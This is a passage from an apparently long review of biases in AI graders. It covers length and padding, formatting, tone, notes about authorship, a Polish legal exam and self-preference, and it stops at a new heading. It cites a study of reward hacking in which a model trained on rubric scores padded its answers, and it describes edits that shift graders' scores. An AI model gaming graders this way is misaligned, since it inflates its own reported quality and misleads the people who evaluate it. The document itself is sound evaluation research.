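Lin also found a strong link between length and score in a study of Taiwanese exam questions, but argues that it is harmless. Among answers to the same question, the median rank correlation between length and score ranged from 0.60 to 0.74 across the six graders. Yet Claude Sonnet 5's answers, at about 520 characters, were 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's, at about 230, and scored almost the same, averaging 0.875 of full marks against 0.868.

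A grader that ignores length can produce this pattern. In the invented example below, a terse writer and a wordy writer each give three answers to one question. The grader awards one mark for each criterion met and nothing else.

| Criteria met | Score | Terse writer | Wordy writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 100 words | 230 words |
| Two | 2 | 200 words | 460 words |
| Three | 3 | 300 words | 690 words |
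| Average | 2 | 200 words | 460 words |

Across the six answers, the rank correlation between length and score is 0.72, because meeting more criteria takes more words. But the wordy writer uses 2.3 times as many words to say the same things and gets the same average score. Lin describes the exam results as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship disappears or reverses when the data are grouped differently.

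Nearly equal averages don't rule out a reward for length, because only two model families wrote the answers and one of them, Sonnet, wrote all the long ones. If Sonnet's answers deserved an average of only 0.825 and the graders added 0.05 to each for its length, Sonnet would still have averaged 0.875. The scores were also close to the maximum, and an answer that already has full marks can't score higher for being longer.

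Lin has good evidence that content mattered more than length. Luna's scores rose with reasoning effort while its answers stayed nearly the same length, and its best sheet scored 0.055 higher than the corresponding Sonnet sheet with fewer than half the characters. Lin would have needed human marks or padded copies of the same answers to find out whether length also raised the score.

A correlation near zero is also ambiguous. *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), which uses rubrics to grade descriptions of images, reports that length and score correlate at −0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's descriptions and 0.17 for Kimi K2.6's. It concludes that its rubrics separate wordiness from quality. But complicated images may need longer descriptions and cause more mistakes, which would lower the correlation and could hide a reward for length.

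### Comparing graders with human markers

Human scores can serve as an estimate of what an answer's content deserves. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that, in a collection of student essays called ASAP 2.0, length had a correlation of 0.71 with human scores and 0.47 with Llama-3.1-70B's scores. The paper suggests that the model followed the rubric while people confused length with quality. Random errors in the model's scores could also explain the difference, because they weaken a score's correlation with everything, including length. In a second collection, ELLIPSE, the model's scores followed length somewhat more closely than the human scores did.

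Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial that uses simulated data, explains a more direct method. The tester subtracts the human score from the grader's score for each answer and fits a line:

grader's score − human score = a + b × length + error.

If b is positive, the grader gives long answers more credit than people do. Neither repeated grading nor high agreement with people would reveal this.

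The method measures only how much more the grader rewards length than people do. If people over-reward length and the grader matches them exactly, b is zero. A grader that avoids extreme marks can also bias the estimate, because it gives strong essays lower marks than people do and weak essays higher marks. If the strong essays are longer, b may be negative even when the grader rewards length.

### Padding experiments

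A tester can avoid these problems by padding a fixed answer with text that adds nothing. Walsh and Ivan (2026) did this in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* with a test of students' personal and professional skills. One question describes two friends who disagree about how to run a group project and asks how they could have worked together better. In the scoring system, GPT-5-series models identify relevant features in an answer, such as ways of resolving the conflict. A regression trained on human ratings then converts the features into a score from 1 to 5.

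The researchers added four kinds of text to 545 answers. The effect in the table is Cohen's d, the average change expressed in standard deviations.

| Text added | Average words | Average score | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 | – |
| A copy of the whole answer | 107.4 | 2.82 | −0.24 (−0.33 to −0.16) |
| The name of the skill being tested | 61.6 | 3.09 | −0.01 (−0.10 to 0.07) |
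| A restatement of the scenario | 95.7 | 3.12 | 0.01 (−0.08 to 0.09) |
| A stock sentence about being respectful | 66.0 | 3.28 | 0.16 (0.08 to 0.24) |

Restating the scenario made the answers 77% longer without changing the average score, and the interval makes an average gain of more than about 0.1 points unlikely. Padding had more effect on older systems. Walsh and Ivan cite a study of a scorer built on an earlier kind of language model, in which duplicating the answer raised scores by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale.

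In their own system, duplication lowered the average score by 0.29 points. They attribute the drop to a loss of clarity and present it as reassuring. But under the considerations test, a penalty for repetition also needs a basis in the rubric.

The stock sentence was a promise to approach the situation in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner". That is relevant to a test of interpersonal skills, so the criteria may require the small gain. The standard deviation of the scores also fell from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests that the sentence helped weak answers most. A student could memorise it, but that is more a weakness of the test than a sign that the grader rewards length.

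Walsh and Ivan's study is the clearest evidence that an AI grader can ignore padding, but they work for Acuity Insights and were testing a system they built. The answers were also very short, and length can't directly affect the score because the regression uses only the features the models look for. Length could more easily affect a grader that returns one overall mark. Ansari and colleagues describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and others in which the researchers paired long medical answers with unrelated questions, and some graders still gave the answers high scores. Walsh and Ivan's system, by contrast, marked off-topic answers down heavily.

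Padding can also change pairwise verdicts. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven graders on pairs of answers, one correct and one with a planted error, then padded the flawed answer to about twice its length. A grader passed only if it chose the correct answer both before and after padding. Most graders did well on the full set of questions, but on a harder subset, the best and worst graders' pass rates were 74 percentage points apart.

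That gap exaggerates the effect of length. The researchers chose the harder subset from questions that at least one of the graders had got wrong, and a grader also fails if it misses the error without any padding. If a grader finds the error 60% of the time and padding never changes its verdict, its pass rate is 60%. And because the researchers padded only the worse answer, a grader biased against long answers would do well. A second arm in which the longer answer is better can detect such a grader. *Judging the Judges* (2026), for example, also cuts useful content from complete answers.

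### Rubrics that make length pay

Even a grader with no preference for length can encourage long answers if its rubric mostly lists things to include. Each extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion, and if the rubric has no criterion for errors or concision, the added sentence doesn't lower the score.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked a model during training on rubric scores, as its average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers met more of the criteria that required something to be present, but length was almost unrelated to whether answers met criteria that required something to be absent. Longer answers also make more claims, any of which may be false. The paper presents these findings as correlations and does not claim that the rubric caused the growth. If it did, the fault lay with the rubric, because a grader is supposed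 to credit each criterion an answer meets.

### Length adjustment in clinical benchmarks

Some medical benchmarks now subtract points for length. HealthBench Professional, which tests models on doctors' conversations with chatbots, uses a formula that *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives as

adjusted score = raw score − c × (length − 2,000),

where length is in characters and c is 0.0000294 for scores between 0 and 1. On a 100-point scale, every 1,000 characters above 2,000 costs 2.94 points. The report, which introduces a medical model called KMed-31B, also applies the formula to HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of the original HealthBench, at 7.84 points per 1,000 characters.

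At that rate, the adjustment can change which model scores higher. On HealthBench Hard, KMed's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700. Their adjusted scores were 25.25 and 41.21. Reversing the formula gives raw scores of about 42 for KMed and 39 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the adjustment turned KMed's narrow lead into a 16-point deficit. The effect was smaller in *MeditronFO* (2026), where extra medical training raised Apertus-70B's HealthBench score by 10.0 points and lengthened its answers from 3,250 to 5,061 characters. The adjustment cut that gain by more than half, to 4.6 points.

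Whether these deductions remove bias or credit that longer answers deserve depends on how the benchmark's designers choose c. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) detail one method, based partly on HealthBench Professional, in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. They asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 Chinese-language medical cases and measured how scores changed with length. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by an average of 0.058 for every 1,000 additional characters. They used this figure to adjust the scores of all ten models in their benchmark.

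But a model asked for detail adds medical content as well as words, so the slope includes the effects of both. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and say the adjusted scores do not remove the influence of length. Much of the rise was probably due to better answers. On a sample of one model's answers, their grader's marks on individual criteria matched the majority view of three doctors about as well as each doctor matched the others. If the grader was equally accurate on the detailed answers, those answers scored higher mainly because they met more criteria.

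To remove only bias, a benchmark would need to estimate c from padded answers instead. In Walsh and Ivan's system, restating the scenario had no measurable effect on scores. For a system like that, c would be close to zero, and any large deduction would take away points earned on merit.

Adjusting for length sometimes changes the rankings. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, it left the order unchanged on cases built from real laboratory reports, but on simpler written cases Kimi K3 replaced Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro in second place. *NoeVera* (Guha Neogi, Mastorakis and colleagues, 2026) adjusted scores for technical research answers to a common length of 1,240 words. The scores moved by less than 0.01 and no ranking changed.

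A formula that adds points for short answers can also reward an empty one. Taken literally, the HealthBench Professional formula raises an empty answer from zero to 5.9 points, and the steeper rate for HealthBench Hard raises it to 15.7. Zhao and colleagues don't let any adjusted score fall below zero, but their formula would still give an empty answer about 0.10 on the laboratory cases, where the weakest model scored 0.182. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a multi-agent medical system, says that HealthBench Professional's deduction applies only above 2,000 characters. That would solve the problem, but *KMed-31B Technical Report* and *MeditronFO* both add points below that length.

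Clipping each answer's score at zero can cause a different problem, because a long answer that earns no points then escapes the length deduction. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), HealthBench Professional instead adjusts each answer's score for length, averages the results, and clips only the average.

A benchmark can also deduct points for length without claiming to correct a bias. Busy doctors may prefer short answers, and *MDIA* deducts points partly because shorter answers may be more desirable and denser in information. On that view, length is a listed consideration with a fixed weight, which the rubric's author is entitled to choose.

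Developers will respond to whatever length penalty a benchmark uses. The developers of MDIA found that its answers of under 2,000 characters scored worst because they left out required content, while above 5,000 characters the deduction outweighed the marks gained. They capped answers at 3,000 characters, and the average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789. At HealthBench Professional's rate, a 1,000-character safety warning has to earn about three points out of 100 to offset the deduction for its length.

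## Do formatting and tone change the score?

Formatting is easier to isolate than length because a tester can add headings and bullet points to an answer without adding any argument. But most tests of formatting and tone have used graders that compare two answers or give one overall score, which leaves a lot of room for these features to affect the result. Few researchers have tested their effect on graders that use a detailed rubric.

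### Markdown against plain prose

In *Judging the Judges*, the independent researcher Sadman Kabir Soumik built 375 controlled pairs of answers. Five models judged each pair, choosing A, B or a tie.

| Difference between the two answers | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Markdown or plain prose, with the same content | 100 |
| Short or expanded | 50 |
| Complete or cut short | 25 |
| None (identical copies) | 50 |
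| Written by different models | 150 |

Markdown uses symbols such as # and * to mark headings, bullet points and bold type. The 100 formatting pairs consist of 50 distinct pairs, each shown in both orders so that a preference for the first answer would cancel out.

Soumik measured each preference with a signed bias score:

b = share of verdicts preferring the target − share preferring the other answer.

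For formatting, the target is the Markdown version. If a grader prefers Markdown in 80 of 100 comparisons, prefers prose in 10, and calls 10 ties, b is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. b is 1 if the grader always prefers Markdown and −1 if it always prefers prose.

| Grader | All topics | Maths | Coding | Factual questions | Following instructions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
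| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.45 |

Most of the graders favored Markdown much more in technical and factual answers than in creative writing, though the figure for each topic is based on only 20 verdicts. Soumik acknowledges that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read.

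To see whether people share the preference, Soumik and a volunteer each chose, for 30 of the pairs, the version they would rather read and use. The last column below shows b calculated from their choices and from the graders' verdicts on the same pairs.

| Who chose | Markdown | Prose | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 57% | 43% | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
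| Llama 3.3-70B | 73% | 3% | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 0.13 |

Four of the five graders preferred Markdown far more consistently than the two people did. But two people are a very small sample, and they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. They also saw rendered headings and bullet points, whereas a language model receives the symbols that produce them.

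A high b can also occur when formatting carries little weight. Because the two answers in each pair have the same content, even a slight preference for tidy layout can decide every comparison. An examiner who cared a hundred times more about accuracy than about headings could still pick the Markdown version every time, which would give a b of 1. To measure the weight, a tester would need pairs in which the plain answer is better by a known amount, for example because it makes one more correct point.

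Soumik got the main results with a short prompt that had no rubric, and tried fuller prompts only as remedies. The short prompt asks for the better answer without excluding formatting, so formatting is an optional consideration under the legal test. Still, the results show that formatting can decide close comparisons, which is a problem for leaderboards that rank models of similar quality. The results may not hold for current graders, because Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025 with models from 2024 and 2025.

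### Wordiness and position

Wordiness affected the five graders differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded short answers from an average of 64 words to 178, following instructions to add detail but no new facts. With the longer answer as the target, b was 0.44 for Llama, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude.

With only 50 pairs, the 95% margin of error on b can be as large as ±0.28, so Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers may be due to chance. In 16 of the pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original, and Soumik counted whichever was longer as the target. All five graders did recognise missing content. When Soumik cut good answers to about 40% of their length, the graders chose the complete version in 88% to 100% of pairs.

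Position seemed to matter very little. On identical copies, b for the first answer was never more than 0.04 in size, but identical copies are the easiest pairs to call a tie. On 400 ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, Soumik had each grader compare the answers in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. The share of ties rose by 8 to 18 percentage points, which means many verdicts changed, either because of the order or through random variation. Xu and colleagues found that the order of the possible scores in a rubric can matter too.

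### Notes, citations and tone

*Inside the Unfair Judge*, from July 2026, tested graders that score one answer at a time. The researchers took 4,500 answers to questions from nine benchmarks and edited each in seven ways, with one version of each edit meant to raise the score and one meant to lower it. Seven models scored the answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the average changes for Llama-3.1-8B, which gave the unedited answers an average of 5.84.

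| Subject of the edit | Version meant to raise the score | Change | Version meant to lower it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other reviewers | Note that 96% rated it highly | −0.46 | Note that only 19% did | −1.56 |
| Author | Note naming an LGBTQ+ advocate | −0.19 | Note naming a known extremist | −0.94 |
| Citations | An invented academic reference | +0.02 | "Citation needed" marks and a note that no cited source supports the claims | −0.79 |
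| Wordiness | Extra linking phrases | +0.16 | Clipped sentences | −0.60 |
| Revision | Note that an editor refined it | +0.77 | Note that it is raw, unreviewed AI output | −0.57 |
| Source | Label "GPT-4" | +0.01 | Label "GPT-2" | −0.38 |
| Tone | Scholarly wording | +0.17 | Emotional wording | −0.07 |

Tone and invented references changed scores little on average, while notes about the answer often changed them a lot. The negative edits lowered every grader's scores. The average drop ranged from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B, and scores from the three smallest open models fell the most.

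For these figures, the grader's instructions were to be very strict and to give 7 or more only to exceptional answers. When GPT-4.1's instructions were only to be fair, its average drop was 0.75 points, about twice as large. None of the prompts contained a rubric.

Even a note reporting good reviews lowered the average score, so Llama may have given a lower score to any answer with a note about reviewers. The experiment had no neutral note, such as one giving the date of submission, to test this. But answers with bad reviews scored 1.10 points lower than the same answers with good reviews. Both versions had a note about reviewers, so that difference must come from what the notes reported.

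The human checks suggest that the edits did not make the answers worse. Graduate students rated quality on a five-point scale, where 3 means equal quality. Their average ratings were between 2.94 and 3.02 for the two kinds of edit that reworded the text, wordiness and tone. For four kinds that left the prose alone, three students compared 250 pairs each, and the averages were between 2.96 and 3.04.

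But the students compared the two versions side by side and could see that only a note or a few marks had changed, while the graders saw one version at a time. A person who read only the answer attributed to a known extremist might also mark it down, so the checks do not show that people would ignore these notes if they also saw only one version.

Some of the notes might also matter under a rubric. If a criterion requires evidence, a warning that no cited source supports the claims is relevant, at least if the warning is true. After the citation edit, Llama's scores fell by 1.25 points on medical research questions but by only 0.41 on school mathematics, where sources matter less. Relying on other reviewers' ratings is harder to defend, because a grader is supposed to judge the answer independently, even though those ratings may predict quality, as a student's earlier marks do.

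### What the edits change inside a model

*Inside the Unfair Judge* also looked inside three open models for a cause of the lower scores. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, which the next layer uses. The researchers recorded the activations just before the model gave its score. The activations for unedited answers formed a tight cluster, and most of those for edited answers lay outside it. Different kinds of edit moved the activations in different directions, and the differences became clearer in later layers.

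The researchers then changed the activations directly, which is known as steering:

h′ = h + αv,

where h is the activation, v is the direction associated with one kind of edit, and α sets how far to move along it. Moving the activations of unedited answers in this direction lowered their scores, as the edit itself had done. Moving the activations of edited answers the opposite way brought their scores back towards the original level. A random direction of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect.

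This is good evidence that these directions can control the score, although the paper does not claim that the edits affect it only through them. The results also do not show that the directions are specific to irrelevant features, because the controls used only random directions and the directions of other edits. A factual error might move the activations in a similar way, and a tester who cancelled that movement would also hide real mistakes from the grader.

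The activations could also help predict which scores an edit will lower. On three benchmarks not used in training, a simple predictor had an AUC of 0.82. This means that, given one answer whose score fell by at least a point and one whose score did not, it would rank them correctly 82% of the time. A language model that read only the text ranked them correctly 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. The method needs access to a model's internals, so a school that rents a commercial grader could not use it.

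### Style against substance in older graders

Much of the concern about style goes back to Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*. They had four models compare answers from Arena-Hard Auto and judge them overall and on each of five criteria. Across the models whose answers were compared, the average style score correlated at 0.999 with the average overall score, compared with 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

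Style scores could correlate almost perfectly with the overall verdicts even if style did not determine them. These correlations compare models' averages, and the later study of schematic adherence found that scores on different criteria tend to rise and fall together.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues also tested the cause more directly by altering all the best-scoring model's answers and having GPT-4o-mini grade them again.

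| Change to the answers | Fall in overall score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

A rude tone lowered the score about seven times as much as a wrong fact. The prompt listed both style and correctness but left their weighting to the grader. Even so, the imbalance resembles the extreme weighting that Justice Mason thought a court could correct. However, the edits differed greatly in size, since the sarcastic edit rewrote the whole answer to be obnoxious, while the factual edit changed one claim and left the rest correct.

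The same researchers built SOS-Bench (Substance Outweighs Style Benchmark) to compare graders' preferences with performance on 19 existing tests of knowledge, safety and instruction following, all with known answers. The two did not correlate. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses graders' preferences to measure accuracy or safety, but it does not show that style caused the mismatch.

Later results on tone are less alarming. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, emotional wording lowered Llama's scores by only 0.07 points out of 10. This result is hard to compare with the earlier one, because the later edit was milder and the later graders scored each answer alone. In a pairwise comparison, a small loss of quality can turn a narrow win into a defeat. Asgari and colleagues' work on security reports also suggests that current graders can detect factual faults when given explicit checks for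 them.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every grader it tested, including GPT-4o, tended to mark down answers that expressed confidence or uncertainty, and marked down uncertainty more. If a rubric covers only whether the final answer is correct, "I think it is Peel" should score the same as "It is certainly Peel". But a hedge can also change what an answer claims. "The famine may have caused the repeal" is a weaker claim than "The famine caused the repeal", so a grader assessing accuracy can properly score them differently.

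### Formatting and spelling under a rubric

There is little direct evidence on how headings, citations or a confident tone affect graders that mark criterion by criterion. Researchers have studied the rubric prompt more. The scoring-format biases described in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based grading, concern rubric order, score labels and the scores attached to reference answers. Chen and colleagues did test formatting, but they chose cut-offs that kept most verdicts stable, so their results can't show how stable a grader is without that adjustment.

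Dev and colleagues tested layout changes with graders that used rubrics but gave overall scores. They added or removed blank lines, inserted extra spaces and indented lines, then recorded how often four graders gave the expected score. The identical copies in the last column are the baseline.

| Material | Three kinds of altered layout | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Student essays, scored 1 to 6 | 35% to 53% | 38% |
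| HarmBench (harmful content) | 50% to 62% | 68% |
| FORTRESS (security risks) | 73% to 83% | 83% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes are more disruptive than paraphrasing. On the essays, however, the graders were on average no less accurate after layout changes than on identical copies, so the errors may be ordinary noise. In the other two sets, accuracy was on average about 13 and 5 percentage points lower after layout changes, but with around ten answers per test, those gaps could also be chance. None of the edits added headings or bullet points, the features Soumik's graders favored.

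The evidence on spelling is better. Walsh and Ivan also added spelling errors to answers in their test of personal and professional skills. Average scores hardly changed until about 35% of the characters were wrong. If errors fall at random, an error rate of 30% puts at least one error in about 83% of five-letter words. Reading level also made little difference, even between sets of answers about six school grades apart.

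Walsh and Ivan want this result because they don't want students to worry about spelling during the test. A grader with the same tolerance would grade poorly under a rubric that awards marks for spelling. The result also concerns averages, so errors may still have changed some individual scores.

### The Polish appeals-board exam

Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, describe a case in which an AI grader and human examiners disagreed sharply. In part of the entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts, candidates write a judgment in an imaginary case. Three models took the 2025 exam, and the official examiners marked their judgments. The researchers then gave the judgments to GPT-4o, along with the marking criteria and a correct legal analysis.

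| Writer | Marker | Legal provisions (of 30) | Language and style (of 10) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Examiners | 0 | 7 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | 28 | 8 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Examiners | 0 | 7 | 30 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 28 | 8 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | Examiners | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 | GPT-4o | 28 | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so all three judgments failed on the examiners' scores and passed easily on GPT-4o's. The examiners found misapplied provisions, citations of nonexistent articles, and self-contradictory reasoning. They admitted that the judgments had looked sound at first glance. GPT-4.1's judgment in particular resembled a professional document until they read it closely.

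It is unknown whether polished legal prose misled GPT-4o, because nobody gave it the same judgment in plainer or clumsier language. Bielik's judgment is evidence that style was not the main influence. The examiners found it too terse to follow, yet GPT-4o gave it only three points less than GPT-4.1's. If style had mattered most, the gap should have been much larger.

Several other explanations fit the scores equally well. GPT-4o may have lacked the information about Polish procurement law needed to detect the false citations, or may not have compared the judgments closely with the correct analysis. It may also give high marks to anything that looks like a serious attempt. All three judgments concerned the same imaginary case and were graded by one model, so the results can't show which explanation is correct.

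The marks are stronger evidence that GPT-4o neglected a required consideration. It gave 28 of 30 points for legal provisions to three judgments that the examiners thought deserved none, even though it had the correct analysis for comparison. Language marks account for only one to five points of the 51-to-77-point gaps between GPT-4o and the examiners, so nearly all the disagreement was about substance. Style could still have affected the substance marks through a halo effect.

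To help settle the cause, a tester could replace the wrong provisions with the right ones without changing the style, then separately rewrite the original in awkward Polish with the same legal content. If the mark for legal provisions changed only after the second edit, style would be the better explanation. If neither edit changed it, GPT-4o was probably giving nearly the same mark to everything.

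### When style is relevant

A grader must consider style whenever a criterion asks for it. The rubric in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), a study of Korean writing assessment, gives 40 points to content, 10 to organisation and 50 to expression. Suppose one essay earns 20 for content, 8 for organisation and 45 for expression, and another earns 35, 8 and 25. The first essay scores higher, 73 to 68, because it is better written, although its content is much weaker. One could object to these weights, but a grader that produces this result has followed the rubric.

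Scoring criteria also limit how much style may affect the score. The Korean rubric gives all 10 points for spelling when errors amount to less than 1% of the words, so a 500-word essay with four errors should get the same spelling mark as one with none. In the Polish exam, clarity and conciseness together were worth two points out of 100, so a change that affects only those qualities should move the total by two points at most.

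Such limits are easy to check when the grader marks each criterion separately. If a tester makes an essay's sentences clumsier without changing what they claim, the mark for clarity may fall, but the mark for factual accuracy should stay the same.

Poor style can justify a lower mark for substance if the writing is so unclear that a careful reader can't tell what the argument is, because the essay then fails any criterion that requires an argument. The Polish examiners took roughly this view of Bielik's judgment. Good style doesn't justify a higher mark for substance in the same way, since a false citation is still false in a well-written essay.

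## Do AI graders favour their own answers?

AI developers often use the same model to write answers and to grade them, so a model that favoured its own work could rise in the rankings without getting better. The best-known evidence of this bias comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), which tested models on summaries of news articles. Models that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more strongly, as Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) recount in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. This suggested that graders rely on who wrote an answer, although authorship is irrelevant to the purpose of almost any rubric.

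But a grader may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, put both possibilities into one formula:

P(grader prefers its own answer) = σ(δ + b).

Here δ is how much better the grader's answer is than the competing one, and b is the grader's bias. Either can produce a high win rate. To separate them, the researchers had three other models judge the same pairs, then subtracted the win rate this panel gave the grader's answers from the win rate the grader gave them.

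In one comparison of answers from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen if anything underrated its own. It preferred them 52.3% of the time, while the panel preferred them 54.5% of the time. Llama preferred Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time, so the two models' figures alone would suggest that Qwen slightly favoured itself. The panel is a rough standard, since it agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 pairs in a check, and gaps of two points mean little.

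### Relying on authorship or sharing a blind spot

Even a grader that overrates its own wrong answers may not be relying on authorship. Suppose a model has learned, incorrectly, that Disraeli carried the repeal of the Corn Laws, and writes an essay that says so. When it grades the essay, it will mark the claim as accurate, but it would do the same for a student who made the same mistake. The grader assessed accuracy, as the rubric required, but got it wrong. A German court could correct this error of assessment as a mistake about the subject, without finding that the examiner had considered anything improper.

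The grader has used an irrelevant consideration only if its mark depends on who wrote the essay, as when it accepts a claim in its own essay but rejects the same claim in the student's.

Both faults give a model marks it hasn't earned and distort leaderboards, but they need different remedies. Hiding the author's identity can't help a grader that has its facts wrong, and a correct answer key may not help one that is lenient towards its own work. To tell the faults apart, a tester has to vary either the apparent author or the mistake while keeping the other the same.

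### Criteria that a program can check

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a computer program can check, so they did not need a panel. Twelve models both wrote and graded answers. One benchmark, IFEval, has 541 requests with instructions such as "no commas". The other, LiveCodeBench, supplied 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests, and the researchers turned each test into a criterion. The grader judged whether a program would pass each test, and running the program showed whether it did.

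For a grader J and a writer G, the overestimation rate is

O(J, G) = failed criteria that J marks as met / all criteria that G failed.

The self-preference ratio compares the grader's rate on its own failures with its average rate on those of unrelated models:

ratio = O(J, J) / average of O(J, G) over unrelated writers G.

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The calculation leaves out other models from the grader's own family. These are some of the results for coding:

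| Grader | Own failures wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failures wrongly passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% (128 of 337) | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% (115 of 578) | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.8% (532 of 1,849) | 13.0% | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% (253 of 853) | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% (1,629 of 2,095) | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% (60 of 953) | 7.6% | 0.8 |

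The ratios were much smaller elsewhere. On IFEval they ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two of the twelve were clearly above 1. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, but this came from wrongly passing 7 of just 32 failures, so it may be due to chance. On HealthBench, the ratios ranged from 0.71 to 1.54, and both Llama models graded their own answers more harshly than other models' answers.

### How few errors can produce a large ratio

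GPT-5 judged 97% of the coding criteria correctly, more than any other grader. Its ratio is so high partly because it wrongly passed only 1.9% of unrelated models' failures. Dividing by such a small number gives a large ratio even when the grader wrongly passes only a moderate share of its own failures. A poor grader can't reach such a high ratio. Llama 4 Maverick wrongly passed 57.9% of unrelated models' failures, so even if it had passed all of its own, its ratio would have been only 1 / 0.579, or 1.7.

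The unearned credit can be counted directly:

extra passes = (own rate − unrelated rate) × number of own failures.

GPT-5 gained (0.380 − 0.019) × 337, or about 122, extra passes, and Llama 4 Maverick gained (0.778 − 0.579) × 2,095, or about 416. Each model faced roughly 5,700 tests, so the extra passes raised GPT-5's score by about 2 percentage points and Llama's by about 7. By this measure, Llama inflated its own score more than GPT-5 did, even though its ratio was 1.3 and GPT-5's was 20.

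GPT-5's result still needs explaining. It missed more than a third of its own failures but fewer than one in fifty failures by unrelated models. The 95% confidence interval for its ratio runs from 17 to 25.

### Are strong models' mistakes harder to spot?

A strong model's remaining mistakes may be subtle ones that any grader would miss. To check, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve graders had judged them. In three of the four groups they report, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15. In the easiest group it was zero, because GPT-5 didn't wrongly pass any of its own failing programs. This is some evidence against the idea that GPT-5 relies on authorship, since a grader that is lenient towards its own work might also be lenient when the mistakes are obvious. Authorship could still matter in doubtful cases.

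In another check, the researchers kept only the tests that both GPT-5 and one rival had failed. The ratio was then 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 against Qwen3-235B, each based on 209 to 247 tests. Difficulty explains part of the original ratio of 20, but GPT-5 was still far more lenient towards its own failures than towards its rivals'.

Neither check rules out the possibility that GPT-5 repeats its own mistakes when it grades. If it misread a problem when it wrote its program, it may misread the problem in the same way when it grades, and so miss its own bug. It could still catch the rival's bug, because two programs can fail the same test because of different bugs.

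The results for related models fit this explanation. OpenAI made both GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B, and GPT-5's ratio for GPT-oss-120B's failures was 11.9. GPT-oss-120B was more lenient towards GPT-5's failures, with a ratio of 9.0, than towards its own, at 6.0. A grader that relied on its own authorship would not be expected to favour a related model's answers over its own. Similar training could lead the two models to miss the same mistakes, and GPT-5's mistakes are probably subtler.

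One result does suggest that authorship matters. The researchers separately asked the nine graders with publicly available weights whether they had written each answer. On coding, the combined ratio was 1.88 for the graders' own programs that they correctly identified as theirs and 0.72 for those they said they had not written. But a grader may be attributing programs to itself because it judges them correct. The blind spot would then lead it both to identify a faulty program as its own and to pass it.

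### Shifts of up to 10 points on HealthBench

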